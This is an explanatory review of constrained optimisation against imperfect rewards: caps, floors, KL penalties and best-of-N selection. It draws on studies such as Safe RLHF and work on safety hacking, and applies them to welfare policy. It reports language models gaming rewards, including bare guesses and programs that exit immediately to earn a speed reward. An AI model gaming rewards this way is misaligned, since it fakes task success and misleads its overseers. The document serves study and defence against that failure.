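The best-known use of this method in language models is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Crowdworkers ranked replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. They then trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, to maximise reward while keeping average cost below a limit, using a multiplier that adjusted during training. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, this gave a better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than any of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. After three rounds, crowdworkers judged 2.45 per cent of replies to the test prompts harmful, down from 53.08 per cent. This is good evidence of a real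 improvement, because people made the judgements rather than the cost model. The improvement wasn't due to the multiplier alone, since the later rounds also added new training data and prompts from deliberate attempts to provoke harmful replies.

Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to be harmless, but found this too hard to enforce and constrained the average instead. Many very safe replies can therefore offset a few very harmful ones, much as a floor on average welfare lets somebody lose badly in one decision. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method also gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even the average constraint, and replaces that constraint with one that must hold with high probability.

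The update varies between systems. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, adds α × λ × J to the logarithm of the multiplier λ, where α is the step size and J is the amount by which average cost exceeds its limit. Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive. If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and J is 0.5, λ rises to about 1.05.

### Finding the proxy point

Safe RLHF limits a separate measure of harm, whereas Moskovitz and colleagues limited the rewards themselves. They used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, so their experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still an unusually direct test of caps, floors and exact targets on the same rewards.

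The model had to supply the next line in everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset, and it received two rewards. METEOR compares the wording of a reply with what the human speaker said, allowing for synonyms. The intent reward comes from a classifier that checks whether the reply does the same kind of thing as the human one, such as asking a question or giving information. As a stand-in for true quality, the researchers used an evaluation score that averaged six other automatic metrics, three that compare wording with the human reply and three that measure how varied the output is.

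They first trained the model on one reward at a time using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. In both cases, the evaluation score rose and then fell as the reward kept growing. They called the reward's value at this peak the "proxy point".

When rewards are correlated, the level at which one becomes harmful depends on how far the other has risen, so a designer can't find each reward's proxy point separately and use both as caps. Suppose two rewards start at zero, quality improves until they add up to 12 and declines after that, and training on either one raises the other by half as much. If the designer trains on the first alone, quality peaks when that reward reaches 8, because the second has then reached 4. The same happens with the second alone. But if both are capped at 8, their sum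 can reach 16. Caps of 6 would hold the sum to 12.

Moskovitz and colleagues therefore plotted the evaluation score against both rewards, fitted a smooth surface to the points and took its highest point. This gave joint proxy points of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, which differed from the points they had found separately. Training towards the joint points produced better evaluation scores. The surface is a rough tool, though, because it is a tenth-degree polynomial with 66 coefficients, fitted to data from runs that each pursued only one reward. The researchers hid regions with little data by a method they describe as purely heuristic, and no training run had reached the predicted best point.

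### Caps, floors and exact targets compared

Knowing the proxy points still leaves open what the system should maximise. The researchers compared ordinary PPO with four ways of using the points.

| Method | What the system maximises | Treatment of each reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | A fixed weighted sum of the two rewards, while staying fairly close to the original model | No threshold |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness to both proxy points, with fixed weights | Should hit its proxy point |
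| All-PPO | The weighted sum of the two rewards | Must not exceed its proxy point |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | Must reach at least its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | Must equal its proxy point |

The two methods that stayed close to the original model, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, had the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The comparison was reasonably fair, because PPO and PPO-SAT used the best weights from ten trial runs each, the same number the researchers used to find the proxy points. The advantage was modest, as the plotted scores for all five methods lie between roughly 0.58 and 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper gives no exact final figures. A gap on this scale also doesn't directly measure a difference in quality, because the researchers set the ends of the scale using the range of each metric in their earlier runs.

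All-PPO is the closest of these methods to a plain cap, and it did worse than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO. It kept both rewards below their proxy points, as intended, but its training was less stable. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between maximising a reward and holding it down, which can make the multipliers swing widely, as in the example of the ten hours of care. The experiment is therefore better evidence for changing the objective than for adding a cap to the old one. ξ-PPO, for example, treats the METEOR score as a condition to meet instead of a reward to maximise.

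The researchers suggest that μ-PPO may have finished slightly behind ξ-PPO because its intent score kept rising past the threshold of 0.48. μ-PPO uses an inequality constraint, which stops adding weight to a reward once the reward reaches its threshold but doesn't push it back down. Training can still raise the reward indirectly, for instance by improving a correlated reward that is still below its own threshold. ξ-PPO uses an equality constraint, which allows a negative multiplier, so any rise in the intent score above 0.48 counted against the policy.

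The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. When the researchers set them 10 per cent lower, ξ-PPO improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower evaluation score. When they set them 10 per cent higher, training pushed both rewards past the point where they were useful and the score fell. With the right thresholds, ξ-PPO was more stable than PPO when training ran for three times the planned length. This is an advantage over a fixed weighting, which designers tune for a particular amount of training.

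### The cost of knowing where to stop

The main objection, which Maier and colleagues raised about breaking points in general, is that finding them requires knowing the true goal. If designers can check true quality during training, they could instead stop training when it begins to fall. Moskovitz and colleagues reply that different rewards stop being useful at different times, so no single stopping time suits them all, which is a good reason to prefer separate thresholds to early stopping. But they accept that every method they tried requires some access to the true evaluation.

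In their experiment they had this access automatically, because the evaluation was a formula. They chose the formula so that pushing either reward too far would lower the score, and say they weren't trying to model human preferences directly. That makes sense for studying a remedy, but the results can't show how often real rewards have a proxy point or whether people would prefer the capped model's replies. The sample outputs give some reason for doubt. In one conversation, after a patient with a sore throat describes the symptoms to a doctor, the ξ-PPO model sensibly asks about fever. The μ-PPO model, which scored nearly as well overall, asks what is wrong with the patient's food.

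The researchers found a way to reduce the training needed to search for thresholds. Their original method needed ten complete training runs of 128,000 steps before the final run. The alternative adjusts the thresholds within a single run of 256,000 steps, using the Nelder–Mead search procedure. With two rewards, it keeps three pairs of thresholds. It uses ξ-PPO to train the model to hit each pair, checks the evaluation score, discards the worst pair and usually tries a new pair on the opposite side of the other two. If better pairs lie in that direction, the search moves towards them. Otherwise it narrows to a smaller area.

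This worked well with a fraction of the computation, but one of the searches they show stopped at a local peak and missed the highest one. They also warn that only a small range of threshold pairs was achievable, so one of the three starting pairs might have been decent by luck. The search may be easier with a single reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of methods with one setting for optimisation strength, true reward either moves in one direction as that setting increases or reverses exactly once. That result doesn't cover two thresholds.

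The faster search needs fewer training steps but still depends on the evaluation, arguably more heavily, because the evaluation score is now used both to guide the search and to judge the result. If the evaluation has errors, the search will tend to select thresholds that benefit from them. The problem is worse for a welfare metric, because finding out whether people are really better off may take years, and locating a peak by experiment requires going past it at least once. Going past it with a welfare policy harms people before anyone learns where the cap should have been, whereas doing so with a chatbot in a laboratory produces some bad dialogue.

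A proxy point found for one system may also not apply to another. Many sets of replies could score 0.48 on intent and 0.23 on METEOR without being equally good. The surface reflects only the replies GPT-2 learned in those runs, and a more capable model might reach the same scores in a way the researchers never saw. Both μ-PPO and ξ-PPO address this by selecting the policy closest to the original model, which helps only if the proxy reward is accurate for ordinary behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyses a model with five possible outputs and a true reward of about 0.31 before optimisation. When the proxy overrates rare, poor outputs, stronger optimisation first raises true reward to about 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40. When the proxy instead overrates an output that is already common, even a method that can make only limited changes ends with a proxy reward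 of 0.87 and a true reward of 0.04.

### Caps in the running example

Suppose a designer forbids any policy that gives someone a measured score above 7. This excludes C, where the first person scores 13, and D, where both people score 9. The system picks B over A, with a true total of 13. If the cap is 9 instead, D is allowed again and the system picks D, with a true total of 8.

The result changes if scores above the cap are allowed but earn no extra credit. With a cap of 7, D counts as 7 + 7 = 14 and B as 7 + 6 = 13, so the system still picks D. The table compares the two versions.

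| Cap on each measured score | Chosen if the cap forbids higher scores | True total | Chosen if higher scores earn no extra credit | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | 10 | B or D (tied at 12) | 13 or 8 |
| 7 | B | 13 | D | 8 |
| 8 | B | 13 | D | 8 |
| 9 | D | 8 | D | 8 |

Forbidding high scores works here if the cap is at least 7 and below 9. A cap below 7 also excludes B, so the system leaves things as they are. Withholding credit never makes B the outright winner. At best it produces a tie, which another rule must break, such as a preference for staying close to current practice.

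The drawback of the successful cap is that it affects accurate high scores as well as inflated ones. It excludes C along with D, although C's scores are correct and its true total of 15 is the highest available. Someone who cares about the second person may be glad to lose C, but the cap excludes C because the first person's score is high, not because the second person's is low.

The cap can also cause relocation. A fifth policy might coach people more discreetly, so that both report 7 while each has a true welfare of 4.5. This policy satisfies a cap of 7 and has a measured total of 14, so the system chooses it over B. Its true total is 9, which is worse than doing nothing. The cap works in the original example only because the one policy that inflates reports happens to produce very high scores.

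### What later experiments found

Withholding credit works better in practice than in the example. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with a ceiling on the reward, so that a reply scoring above 5, for instance, earned only 5. Lower ceilings reduced the damage from overoptimisation. The researchers measured this by using a separate language model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the trained model's replies with those of the original. This comparison is better evidence than a score the system was trained on, although it isn't a human judgement. The training also penalised moving away from the original model, and this penalty can still separate replies that all earn the maximum.

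The results depended heavily on how the reward was limited. Fu and colleagues got their best results from a smooth curve that compares each reply's score with the score of a reference reply, rises quickly at first and then flattens out. On a standard benchmark, the resulting model beat the original 71 per cent of the time after adjusting for length, compared with 0.1 per cent for a model trained on the unmodified reward. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average produced a win rate of zero, probably because the running average and the cap both rise as the model learns to exploit the reward.

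Some of the benefit may come from more stable training rather than a weaker incentive to exploit errors. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make its predictions unreliable. The smooth curve helped less under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several replies to the same prompt instead of using a critic.

Caps also don't settle how a system should trade one reward against another. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) study a main reward that is hard to earn, such as for a correct answer, combined with an easy one, such as for a short answer. Each reward is either 0 or 1, so neither can exceed 1. Suppose a quick guess is always short and is correct 10 per cent of the time, while a careful answer is correct 91 per cent of the time but short only 10 per cent of the time. Adding the rewards gives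 the guess 1.1 on average and the careful answer 1.01, so the system learns to guess. Li and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of GRPO training, this happens even if the system initially strongly favours the careful answer.

They observed the same pattern in Qwen and Llama language models with up to 30 billion parameters. Some learned to reply with a bare guess of a few tokens, and others wrote programs that exited immediately to earn a reward for speed. Correctness fell substantially under constrained methods as well as under adding the rewards together. Their remedy gives credit for the easy reward only when the main one is also satisfied. With this remedy and a reward for brevity, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved 58 per cent of problems within four attempts, compared with 22 per cent when the rewards were added. The remedy depends on a main reward that is hard to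 fake, such as one for mathematical answers that a program can check, and a welfare metric has no comparable check.

Constrained training can also go wrong because of how rewards are scaled. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of replies by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that combining the reward and the constraints before this step distorts the effect of the multipliers. If helpfulness varies by ten points between replies and harm by only one, a multiplier of 1 on harm has very little influence. Rescaling each part before combining them restores the intended weights. The system then follows its constraints more closely, but this doesn't correct the incentives. Li and colleagues found that a system trained with separately rescaled rewards still learned to favour the easy one.

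Other researchers apply constraints after training, without changing the model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, keep the objective of Safe RLHF but calculate a single multiplier from a small set of prompts. The system generates several replies and selects the one with the highest reward minus the multiplier times the cost. Raising the multiplier never increases the expected cost in their model, so a simple search can find the right value. The method worked better than the other selection methods they tested and came close to methods that retrain the model. The constraint again limits only the average cost, and the multiplier may be wrong if users' prompts differ from those used to set it.

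*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the model write its own constraints, in the form of three to five specific safety rules, before it starts a task. The model then generates several candidate actions, combines and revises them, and selects one that is both safe and effective. In one test, models repeatedly rewrote tweets to attract more engagement. With GPT-4, the share of attempts in which the tweets grew more toxic fell from 76 to 37 per cent. Part of that fall is unsurprising, because the method uses toxicity scores to choose between candidates. A simpler prompt that told the model to put safety first did better than LCO on two of the four models tested, all of which are now old.

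A more selective approach is to cap only the part of a reward that causes trouble. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare a model's replies before and after training to reconstruct the reward it seems to have learned. They split this reward into interpretable features and flag those that contribute unusually heavily to known examples of exploitation. One of their four remedies then maximises the rest of the reward while capping the flagged part, typically at 10 to 20 per cent of its original level, with a multiplier that rises whenever the cap is exceeded. Across the four remedies, exploitation fell significantly and general abilities stayed within 3 per cent of their previous level. In the running example, such a cap could exclude D and keep C, because it would limit the gains from coaching and leave accurate high scores alone. But the researchers need examples of an exploit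 before they can identify the features behind it, so a form of coaching that nobody has noticed would remain uncapped.

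## When the constraint is itself an imperfect measure

A system enforces a floor or a cap by measuring whether each policy breaks it, for example with a survey or a trained classifier, and some bad policies pass by mistake. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that even a few such mistakes can do a lot of harm when the system also picks the highest-scoring policy among those that pass. If one in a thousand of the passing policies is bad, the system can still choose a bad one far more often than one time in a thousand.

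They study constrained best-of-N selection, in which a system draws N candidates at random from a reference policy, such as replies from a language model. A learned constraint model scores each candidate, and the system discards those below a threshold. A learned reward model then ranks the rest, and the system returns the top one, or nothing if none remain. A larger N makes the system optimise harder because it has more candidates to search.

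This procedure fails in two stages. In the first, contamination, the constraint model wrongly admits some bad candidates. In the second, amplification, the reward model ranks those candidates above the acceptable ones, so the system returns a bad candidate more often than it would by choosing at random from those that passed. Wachi and colleagues call the result safety hacking. It comes purely from selection and occurs even when nobody designed a candidate to get past the constraint.

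### Why failure can become almost certain

The simplest case has two candidates. Each draw produces the bad one with a small probability e and the acceptable one otherwise. Both pass the constraint model, but the bad one scores slightly higher on the reward model, so the system returns it whenever it appears. The chance that it never appears in N draws is (1 − e)^N, so the probability of failure is 1 − (1 − e)^N.

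If e is 0.001, the system fails 0.1 per cent of the time with one draw, 9.5 per cent with 100, 63 per cent with 1,000 and 99.3 per cent with 5,000. If the bad candidate were ten times rarer, the system would still reach the same failure rate with about ten times as many draws.

Both models would do very well on an ordinary accuracy test. The constraint model is wrong only about the bad candidate, which is so rare that the model's root-mean-square error is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the threshold is 0.95. The reward model's error can be arbitrarily small, because only the order of the two scores matters.

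In realistic cases there are many candidates of each kind and their scores overlap. Choose any reward score t. Let p be the chance that a single draw gives an acceptable candidate that passes the constraint and scores above t, and let q be the same chance for a bad candidate. The probability of failure is then at least

(1 − p)^N − (1 − p − q)^N.

This is the chance that no acceptable survivor scores above t while at least one bad survivor does. Suppose we can raise t as N grows so that the expected number of acceptable survivors above it, Np, approaches zero while the expected number of bad ones, Nq, grows without limit. The first term then approaches 1 and the second approaches 0, so failure becomes almost certain. For example, if 1 per cent of draws are bad candidates that outscore every acceptable one, the system fails at least 63 per cent of the time with 100 draws and at least 99 per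 cent with 500.

Average errors can't reveal this danger because they mostly reflect ordinary candidates, while a system with a large N returns extreme ones. The danger requires a heavier tail of reward scores in the bad group than in the acceptable group, and a wider spread is enough to produce one. If the reward model's errors follow a bell curve in both groups but vary more for bad candidates, the highest bad score overtakes the highest acceptable one as N grows, even if bad candidates are rarer and truly worth less.

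### A simulation with three kinds of candidate

Wachi and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a simulation. Of every 100 candidates, on average, 39 are acceptable and pass the constraint, 1 is bad but passes by mistake, and the constraint model correctly rejects the other 60. Acceptable candidates have a true reward of 0.8, and the bad one that passes has 0.2. The reward model adds random error to these values, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for acceptable candidates and 1.0 for bad ones.

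With one draw, 2.3% of the candidates the system returned were bad. With 8,192 draws, 99.96% were bad. Over the same range, the average true reward fell from about 0.786 to 0.200, the value of a bad candidate. This happens because, although about 3,200 acceptable candidates and only 82 bad ones survive among 8,192 draws, the best bad score is about 2.6, while the best acceptable score is typically about 1.5.

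The researchers ran further simulations to isolate the cause. When they gave both groups the same spread of errors, the failure rate fell to zero by 32 draws. With an intermediate spread of 0.6 for bad candidates, it reached 0.697 at 8,192 draws. When they picked at random among the survivors, it stayed near its starting level at every number of draws. The constraint model was equally accurate in all these runs, so its accuracy alone can't predict how often the system fails. But the researchers chose the error distributions, so the simulation doesn't show how often real reward models' errors vary more for bad candidates than for good ones.

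### Two reward models, opposite results

The language-model test of that question used 714 requests from public safety benchmarks and 256 replies to each from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The constraint model was Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text. The reward model was Beaver, from the Safe RLHF project. A separate classifier stood in for true safety, so a failure is a reply that Llama Guard passed but the other classifier labelled unsafe.

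Failures rose from 9.1 per cent with one reply to 13.4 per cent with 256. The researchers then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the replies, filter and safety labels the same. Failures now fell to 6.8 per cent.

The system can fail either because every surviving reply is unsafe or because an unsafe reply outranks a safe one that also survived. The table shows these two kinds of failure separately.

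| | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate with one reply | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Failure rate with 256 replies | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| Part where no safe reply survived | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Part where an unsafe reply outranked a safe one | 11.7% | 5.3% |

Drawing more replies made it more likely that at least one safe reply survived, which reduced the first kind of failure equally under both reward models. The results differed only because the models ranked the survivors differently. Unsafe survivors had the heavier tail of high scores under Beaver, while safe survivors did under Skywork. More search favours whichever group gets the highest reward scores, so it is not harmful in itself, and the same constraint model can be adequate with one reward model and inadequate with another.

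Wachi and colleagues don't explain why the two reward models differ. One plausible reason is that Safe RLHF's reward model learned only from judgements of helpfulness, so it could rate a thorough answer to a harmful request highly. If so, separating the reward from the constraint has a drawback, because the system then depends on the constraint model to detect everything the reward doesn't measure.

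The exact failure rates are uncertain, because some disagreements between the two classifiers are probably mistakes by the one treated as the truth. The comparison between reward models is more reliable, since it uses the same labels throughout. With a different filter, ShieldGemma, and the Beaver reward, failures rose less, from 12.1 to 14.8 per cent, again because unsafe replies outranked safe ones. None of these rates is close to 100 per cent, but the theorem concerns N growing without limit, and its condition may hold for only some requests. Skywork's good result up to 256 replies therefore doesn't guarantee one at 10,000.

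### A limit on concentration

Amplification requires the system to concentrate on a small part of what the constraint admits. A designer can limit this concentration without knowing which candidates are bad. Let κ be the share of bad candidates among those that pass, so that picking a survivor at random fails with probability κ. Any other selection rule changes the survivors' probabilities, and the chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far it changes them. Wachi and colleagues prove that

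probability of failure ≤ κ + √(χ² × κ × (1 − κ)).

The proof uses the factor by which the rule multiplies each survivor's probability. These factors average 1, and χ² is their average squared distance from 1. When κ is small, a rule can fail often only if it multiplies the probability of rare candidates by a large factor, which makes χ² large. In the simulation, κ is 0.01 / 0.40 = 0.025, so a rule that always returned a bad candidate would need a χ² of 39. A rule limited to a χ² of 1 can fail at most about 18 per cent of the time, however many candidates it searches.

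The bound limits amplification but does not reduce contamination. Even with a χ² of zero, when the rule picks survivors at random, it fails with probability κ. The divergence depends only on how much each probability changes, so it cannot be used to tell which candidates passed by mistake. Lowering κ requires a better constraint model, and the second term, which allows for amplification, shrinks only with the square root of κ. If contamination falls to a hundredth of its former level, that term falls only to about a tenth.

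To apply the limit, the researchers clip extreme scores, then maximise the expected reward minus β/2 times χ². The solution never selects a survivor scoring below a cut-off, and selects each of the others with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. In the simulation with β at 1, the failure rate stayed between 1.5 and 2.4 per cent for every N, and the average true reward stayed near 0.79. The guarantee was much weaker, since it only rules out failure rates above about 34 per cent. With β at 0.02, the rule behaved more like plain maximisation and failed 15 per cent of the time at the largest N.

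The limit can also make things worse. With the Skywork reward and 256 replies, the regularised rule failed 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.8 per cent for taking the top reply. Skywork ranked safe replies highest, so restraining the selection lost part of that benefit. A designer who doesn't know whether their reward model ranks safe replies highest may still prefer the limit, in case it doesn't.

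Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, earlier used a chi-squared penalty for an imperfect reward with no constraint. They prove that best-of-N selection eventually gets worse as N grows, while their penalised version doesn't. In their tests on school mathematics problems, taking the top-scoring answer first raised accuracy and then lowered it as N grew. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions average squared error as the measure of a reward model's quality and treats the choice of chi-squared as ad hoc, but it agrees that a large N can cause failures. The first criticism fits the two-candidate case, where failure is nearly certain even though the average error is tiny.

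Contamination causes trouble even when the options aren't ranked. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies systems that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. Such a system satisfices, because it takes the first option that passes. The tests miss some bugs, and more attempts can't reduce the chance that a passing program is wrong, so accuracy has a ceiling regardless of computing power. When the researchers penalised wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

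### The running example with many proposals

Suppose the system draws proposals from a source, instead of seeing all four policies at once. The source suggests A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent, C 9 per cent and D 1 per cent. A floor of 5 on measured scores rejects C and admits D. The system draws N proposals and, from those that meet the floor, picks the one with the highest measured total.

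| Proposals drawn | Chance that the system picks D | Average true total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 11.0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 12.4 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.8 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 8.0 |

The first row leaves out the cases where the only proposal is C and the system returns nothing. A little search helps, because the system usually finds B before it finds D. With 100 proposals, the average true total is already below the status quo of 10, even though the floor and the share of D among the proposals haven't changed.

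With the chi-squared penalty and β at 1, the chance of D settles at about 8.5 per cent as N grows, and the average true total at about 12.6. This is better than any row of the table. But D is still nearly eight times as likely as under a random choice among the survivors, and no value of β greater than zero removes it.

### The same effect in engineering and health policy

Engineers face a similar problem when they train a model to predict whether a design will work and then search for the cheapest design that the model predicts will work. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) reports that such designs often violate the true requirement. It proposes adding a safety margin to the learned constraint and provides a feasibility guarantee under an independence assumption.

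Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, tested margins of this kind on a chemical reactor, a chemical plant and a city water network. They set a constant margin large enough for about 90 per cent of randomly chosen designs. Without the margin, 37 to 51 per cent of the designs that the optimiser returned broke the true constraint, depending on the problem; with it, 35 to 49 per cent did. In a further test on the reactor and the plant, a margin that covered about 90 per cent of random designs covered as few as 17 per cent of the returned ones. Random designs equally close to the limit did better in almost every run, so the optimiser's choice was responsible rather than a general weakness near the limit.

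To address this, they test the constraint on the decisions the optimiser actually returns. They solve 300 new problems, check each answer with a full simulation, and approve a margin only if at most 19 answers fail. The target was a failure rate of no more than 12 per cent. When they rechecked 30 margins on fresh problems, the 22 approved margins failed at most 5 per cent of the time, and the 8 rejected margins failed between 13 and 20 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence for the method where a reliable simulation exists.

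*Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints* (Sun, 2021) shows what can be lost by using a larger margin. It uses data from an experiment in Oregon to choose who should qualify for Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The aim is to raise the number of people who report good health without spending more per enrollee than the existing rule does. The constraint is a budget rather than a floor, but the policymaker again has to estimate whether a policy meets it.

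In 500 simulated samples, a rule that treated the estimated cost as the true cost broke the budget 35.4 per cent of the time, according to Sun's results table (the text gives 19.4 per cent). A more cautious rule broke it 8 per cent of the time but lost about 60 per cent of the achievable health gain, while the first rule lost 6 per cent. Sun also proves that, when many populations are plausible, no rule can guarantee both near-certain compliance and near-best welfare in all of them, even with very large samples.

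### Floors judged by surveys or learned models

Wachi and colleagues don't study welfare, so applying these results to welfare floors is an inference. The measured floor corresponds to the constraint model, and the measured total corresponds to the reward. Contamination then means that a policy leaves someone below the floor while the measure puts that person above it.

Learned measures of poverty are prone to this error. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) uses satellite images to predict household wealth in about 70,000 African neighbourhoods on an index from 0 to 100. With similar data, *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) finds that an uncorrected model tends to overestimate wealth in poorer regions and underestimate it in richer ones. *Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact* (2021)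 explains that predictions usually vary less than the true values.

Suppose the average neighbourhood scores 40 and the model shrinks every difference from that average by 30 per cent. A neighbourhood whose true score is 20 then gets a prediction of 26 and passes a floor of 25. Every neighbourhood with a true score between about 18.6 and 25 also passes, although its residents are among the people the floor is meant to protect. Statistical corrections can remove most of the average bias, but errors about particular places remain, and a system that searches for high scores can still select for those errors.

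Amplification may also be worse for welfare floors than for the language models. In those tests the filter and the reward were separate models, so their errors could be largely unrelated, but a welfare floor and a welfare total usually come from the same survey answers. Anything that inflates a person's answer enough to clear the floor also raises the total, so wrongly admitted policies will tend to have inflated totals, as policy D does. A designer could reduce this overlap by measuring the floor differently, for instance through household visits, while maximising the survey total, although the Beaver result shows that separate measures can still fail together.

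Amplification may be weaker in ordinary government, because a ministry that compares five proposals searches far less than a system that draws thousands. An AI system that generates and tests policies would be closer to the dangerous case, but the theorems cover only independent draws, and such a system would probably use earlier scores to guide its next proposals. Wachi and colleagues suggest that guided search may amplify errors more strongly, but they leave the question open.

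Thind and colleagues' remedy would apply here too, since it amounts to checking the floor on the policies the system selects instead of on a random sample. Engineers can check a pipe design in simulation before anyone builds it, but checking whether a selected policy keeps everyone above the floor may mean trying it on some of the people the floor is meant to protect.

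## Penalising departure from a reference policy

Unlike floors, caps and learned constraints, a status-quo penalty discourages large changes of every kind, including harmful ones that nobody has thought of. It is the usual safeguard when developers train a language model against a reward model. The system maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy,

where the reference policy is often the language model as it was before this training. A larger β means a stronger penalty, so β plays the role of 1/λ in the earlier version. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers add the penalty because a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, explain the hope behind it. A reward model should be more accurate on replies like the ones it learned from,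 so a policy that stays close to the reference should meet smaller errors.

### What the penalty does to each option

Suppose option i scores s_i, the reference policy picks it with probability q_i, and the new policy picks it with probability p_i. The system chooses the p_i to maximise

sum of p_i s_i − β × sum of p_i ln(p_i / q_i).

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one option to another can't raise this total, so a little extra probability must be worth the same for every option. For option i, it is worth s_i − β ln(p_i / q_i) − β. Setting this equal to one constant for all options and solving for p_i gives

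p_i = q_i × exp(s_i / β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The system therefore multiplies each option's reference probability by exp(score/β) and rescales.

*GARDO* (2025), which uses the penalty to train image generators, states the same result as odds. The odds of one option over another are their reference odds times exp(score difference/β). A lead of β points multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a lead of 5β points by about 148. True value doesn't appear in the formula, so an inflated score has the same effect as an accurate one.

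The penalty grows slowly as the chosen option becomes rarer under the reference policy. A policy that always picks option i has a KL divergence of ln(1/q_i), which is 4.6 if the reference policy picks that option one time in a hundred and only 20.7 if it does so one time in a billion. *ARMOR* (2026) also points out that the penalty punishes a policy for choosing options the reference policy rarely uses, but not for abandoning valid options it does use. In experiments with language models, raising β sharply reduced the divergence that the penalty measures, but a divergence that counts abandoned options fell much more slowly.

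### The four policies under the penalty

Suppose the people who now make the decision choose A 80 per cent of the time, B 15 per cent, C 4 per cent and D 1 per cent. The expected true total under this reference policy is 10.63. The table shows what happens when a system maximises the measured total minus the penalty.

| β | A | B | C | D | Expected measured total | Expected true total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
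| Reference policy | 80% | 15% | 4% | 1% | 10.7 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 24% | 10% | 6% | 11.7 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 32% | 27% | 19% | 22% | 13.5 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 2% | 8% | 15% | 75% | 17.0 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | under 1% | under 1% | 1% | 99% | 18.0 | 8.1 |

With β at 2, the system picks D about 22 per cent of the time, but it also picks B and C more often, so the true total rises to 11.3. With β at 1, it picks D about 75 per cent of the time and the true total falls to 9.5, below the reference. The true total peaks at about 11.4 when β is near 2.25 and drops below the reference when β is less than about 1.35. The measured total keeps rising as β falls, so a designer can't tell from the scores alone where to stop.

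The gain at β = 2 also goes entirely to the first person. The second person's expected welfare falls from 5.0 under the reference policy to 4.5, because C and D both become more common. The penalty limits the overall change in behaviour without limiting any one person's loss.

### Rare options with enormous scores

The exponential in the solution is dangerous when scores can be very high. Suppose the reference policy corrupts the survey records one time in a billion, and that doing so produces a measured total of 54. With β at 2, the penalised system would corrupt them about 59 per cent of the time.

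Kwa and colleagues analyse an extreme form of this problem, writing the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises. If proxy rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any positive limit on KL divergence from the reference, some policy has an average reward above the target and a divergence below the limit. If the heavy tail comes from the errors while true value has a light tail, such policies can have arbitrarily high average proxy rewards but no more true value than the reference. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

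These policies behave normally almost all the time and very rarely do something with an enormous score. Suppose the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy copies it but picks options scoring above t with probability 10/t. This adds roughly 10 points or more to the average. When t is 1,000, the new policy picks such options 1 per cent of the time and its KL divergence is about 0.15. When t is a million, it picks them once in 100,000 decisions and the divergence is about 0.0003. The new policy's true value barely differs from the reference policy's, because the two nearly always do the same thing.

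With a light tail, the same trick produces a large divergence, because extreme scores are so rare that even occasional use of them is a big departure from the reference policy. If the reference policy scores above t with probability e^(−t), the divergence is about 10 for both values of t. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with a light tail, a policy with a small divergence can gain only a little reward. They also give a condition under which the penalty works well. If error and true value are independent, both have light tails and true value has no upper limit, then the average true value of the best penalised policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

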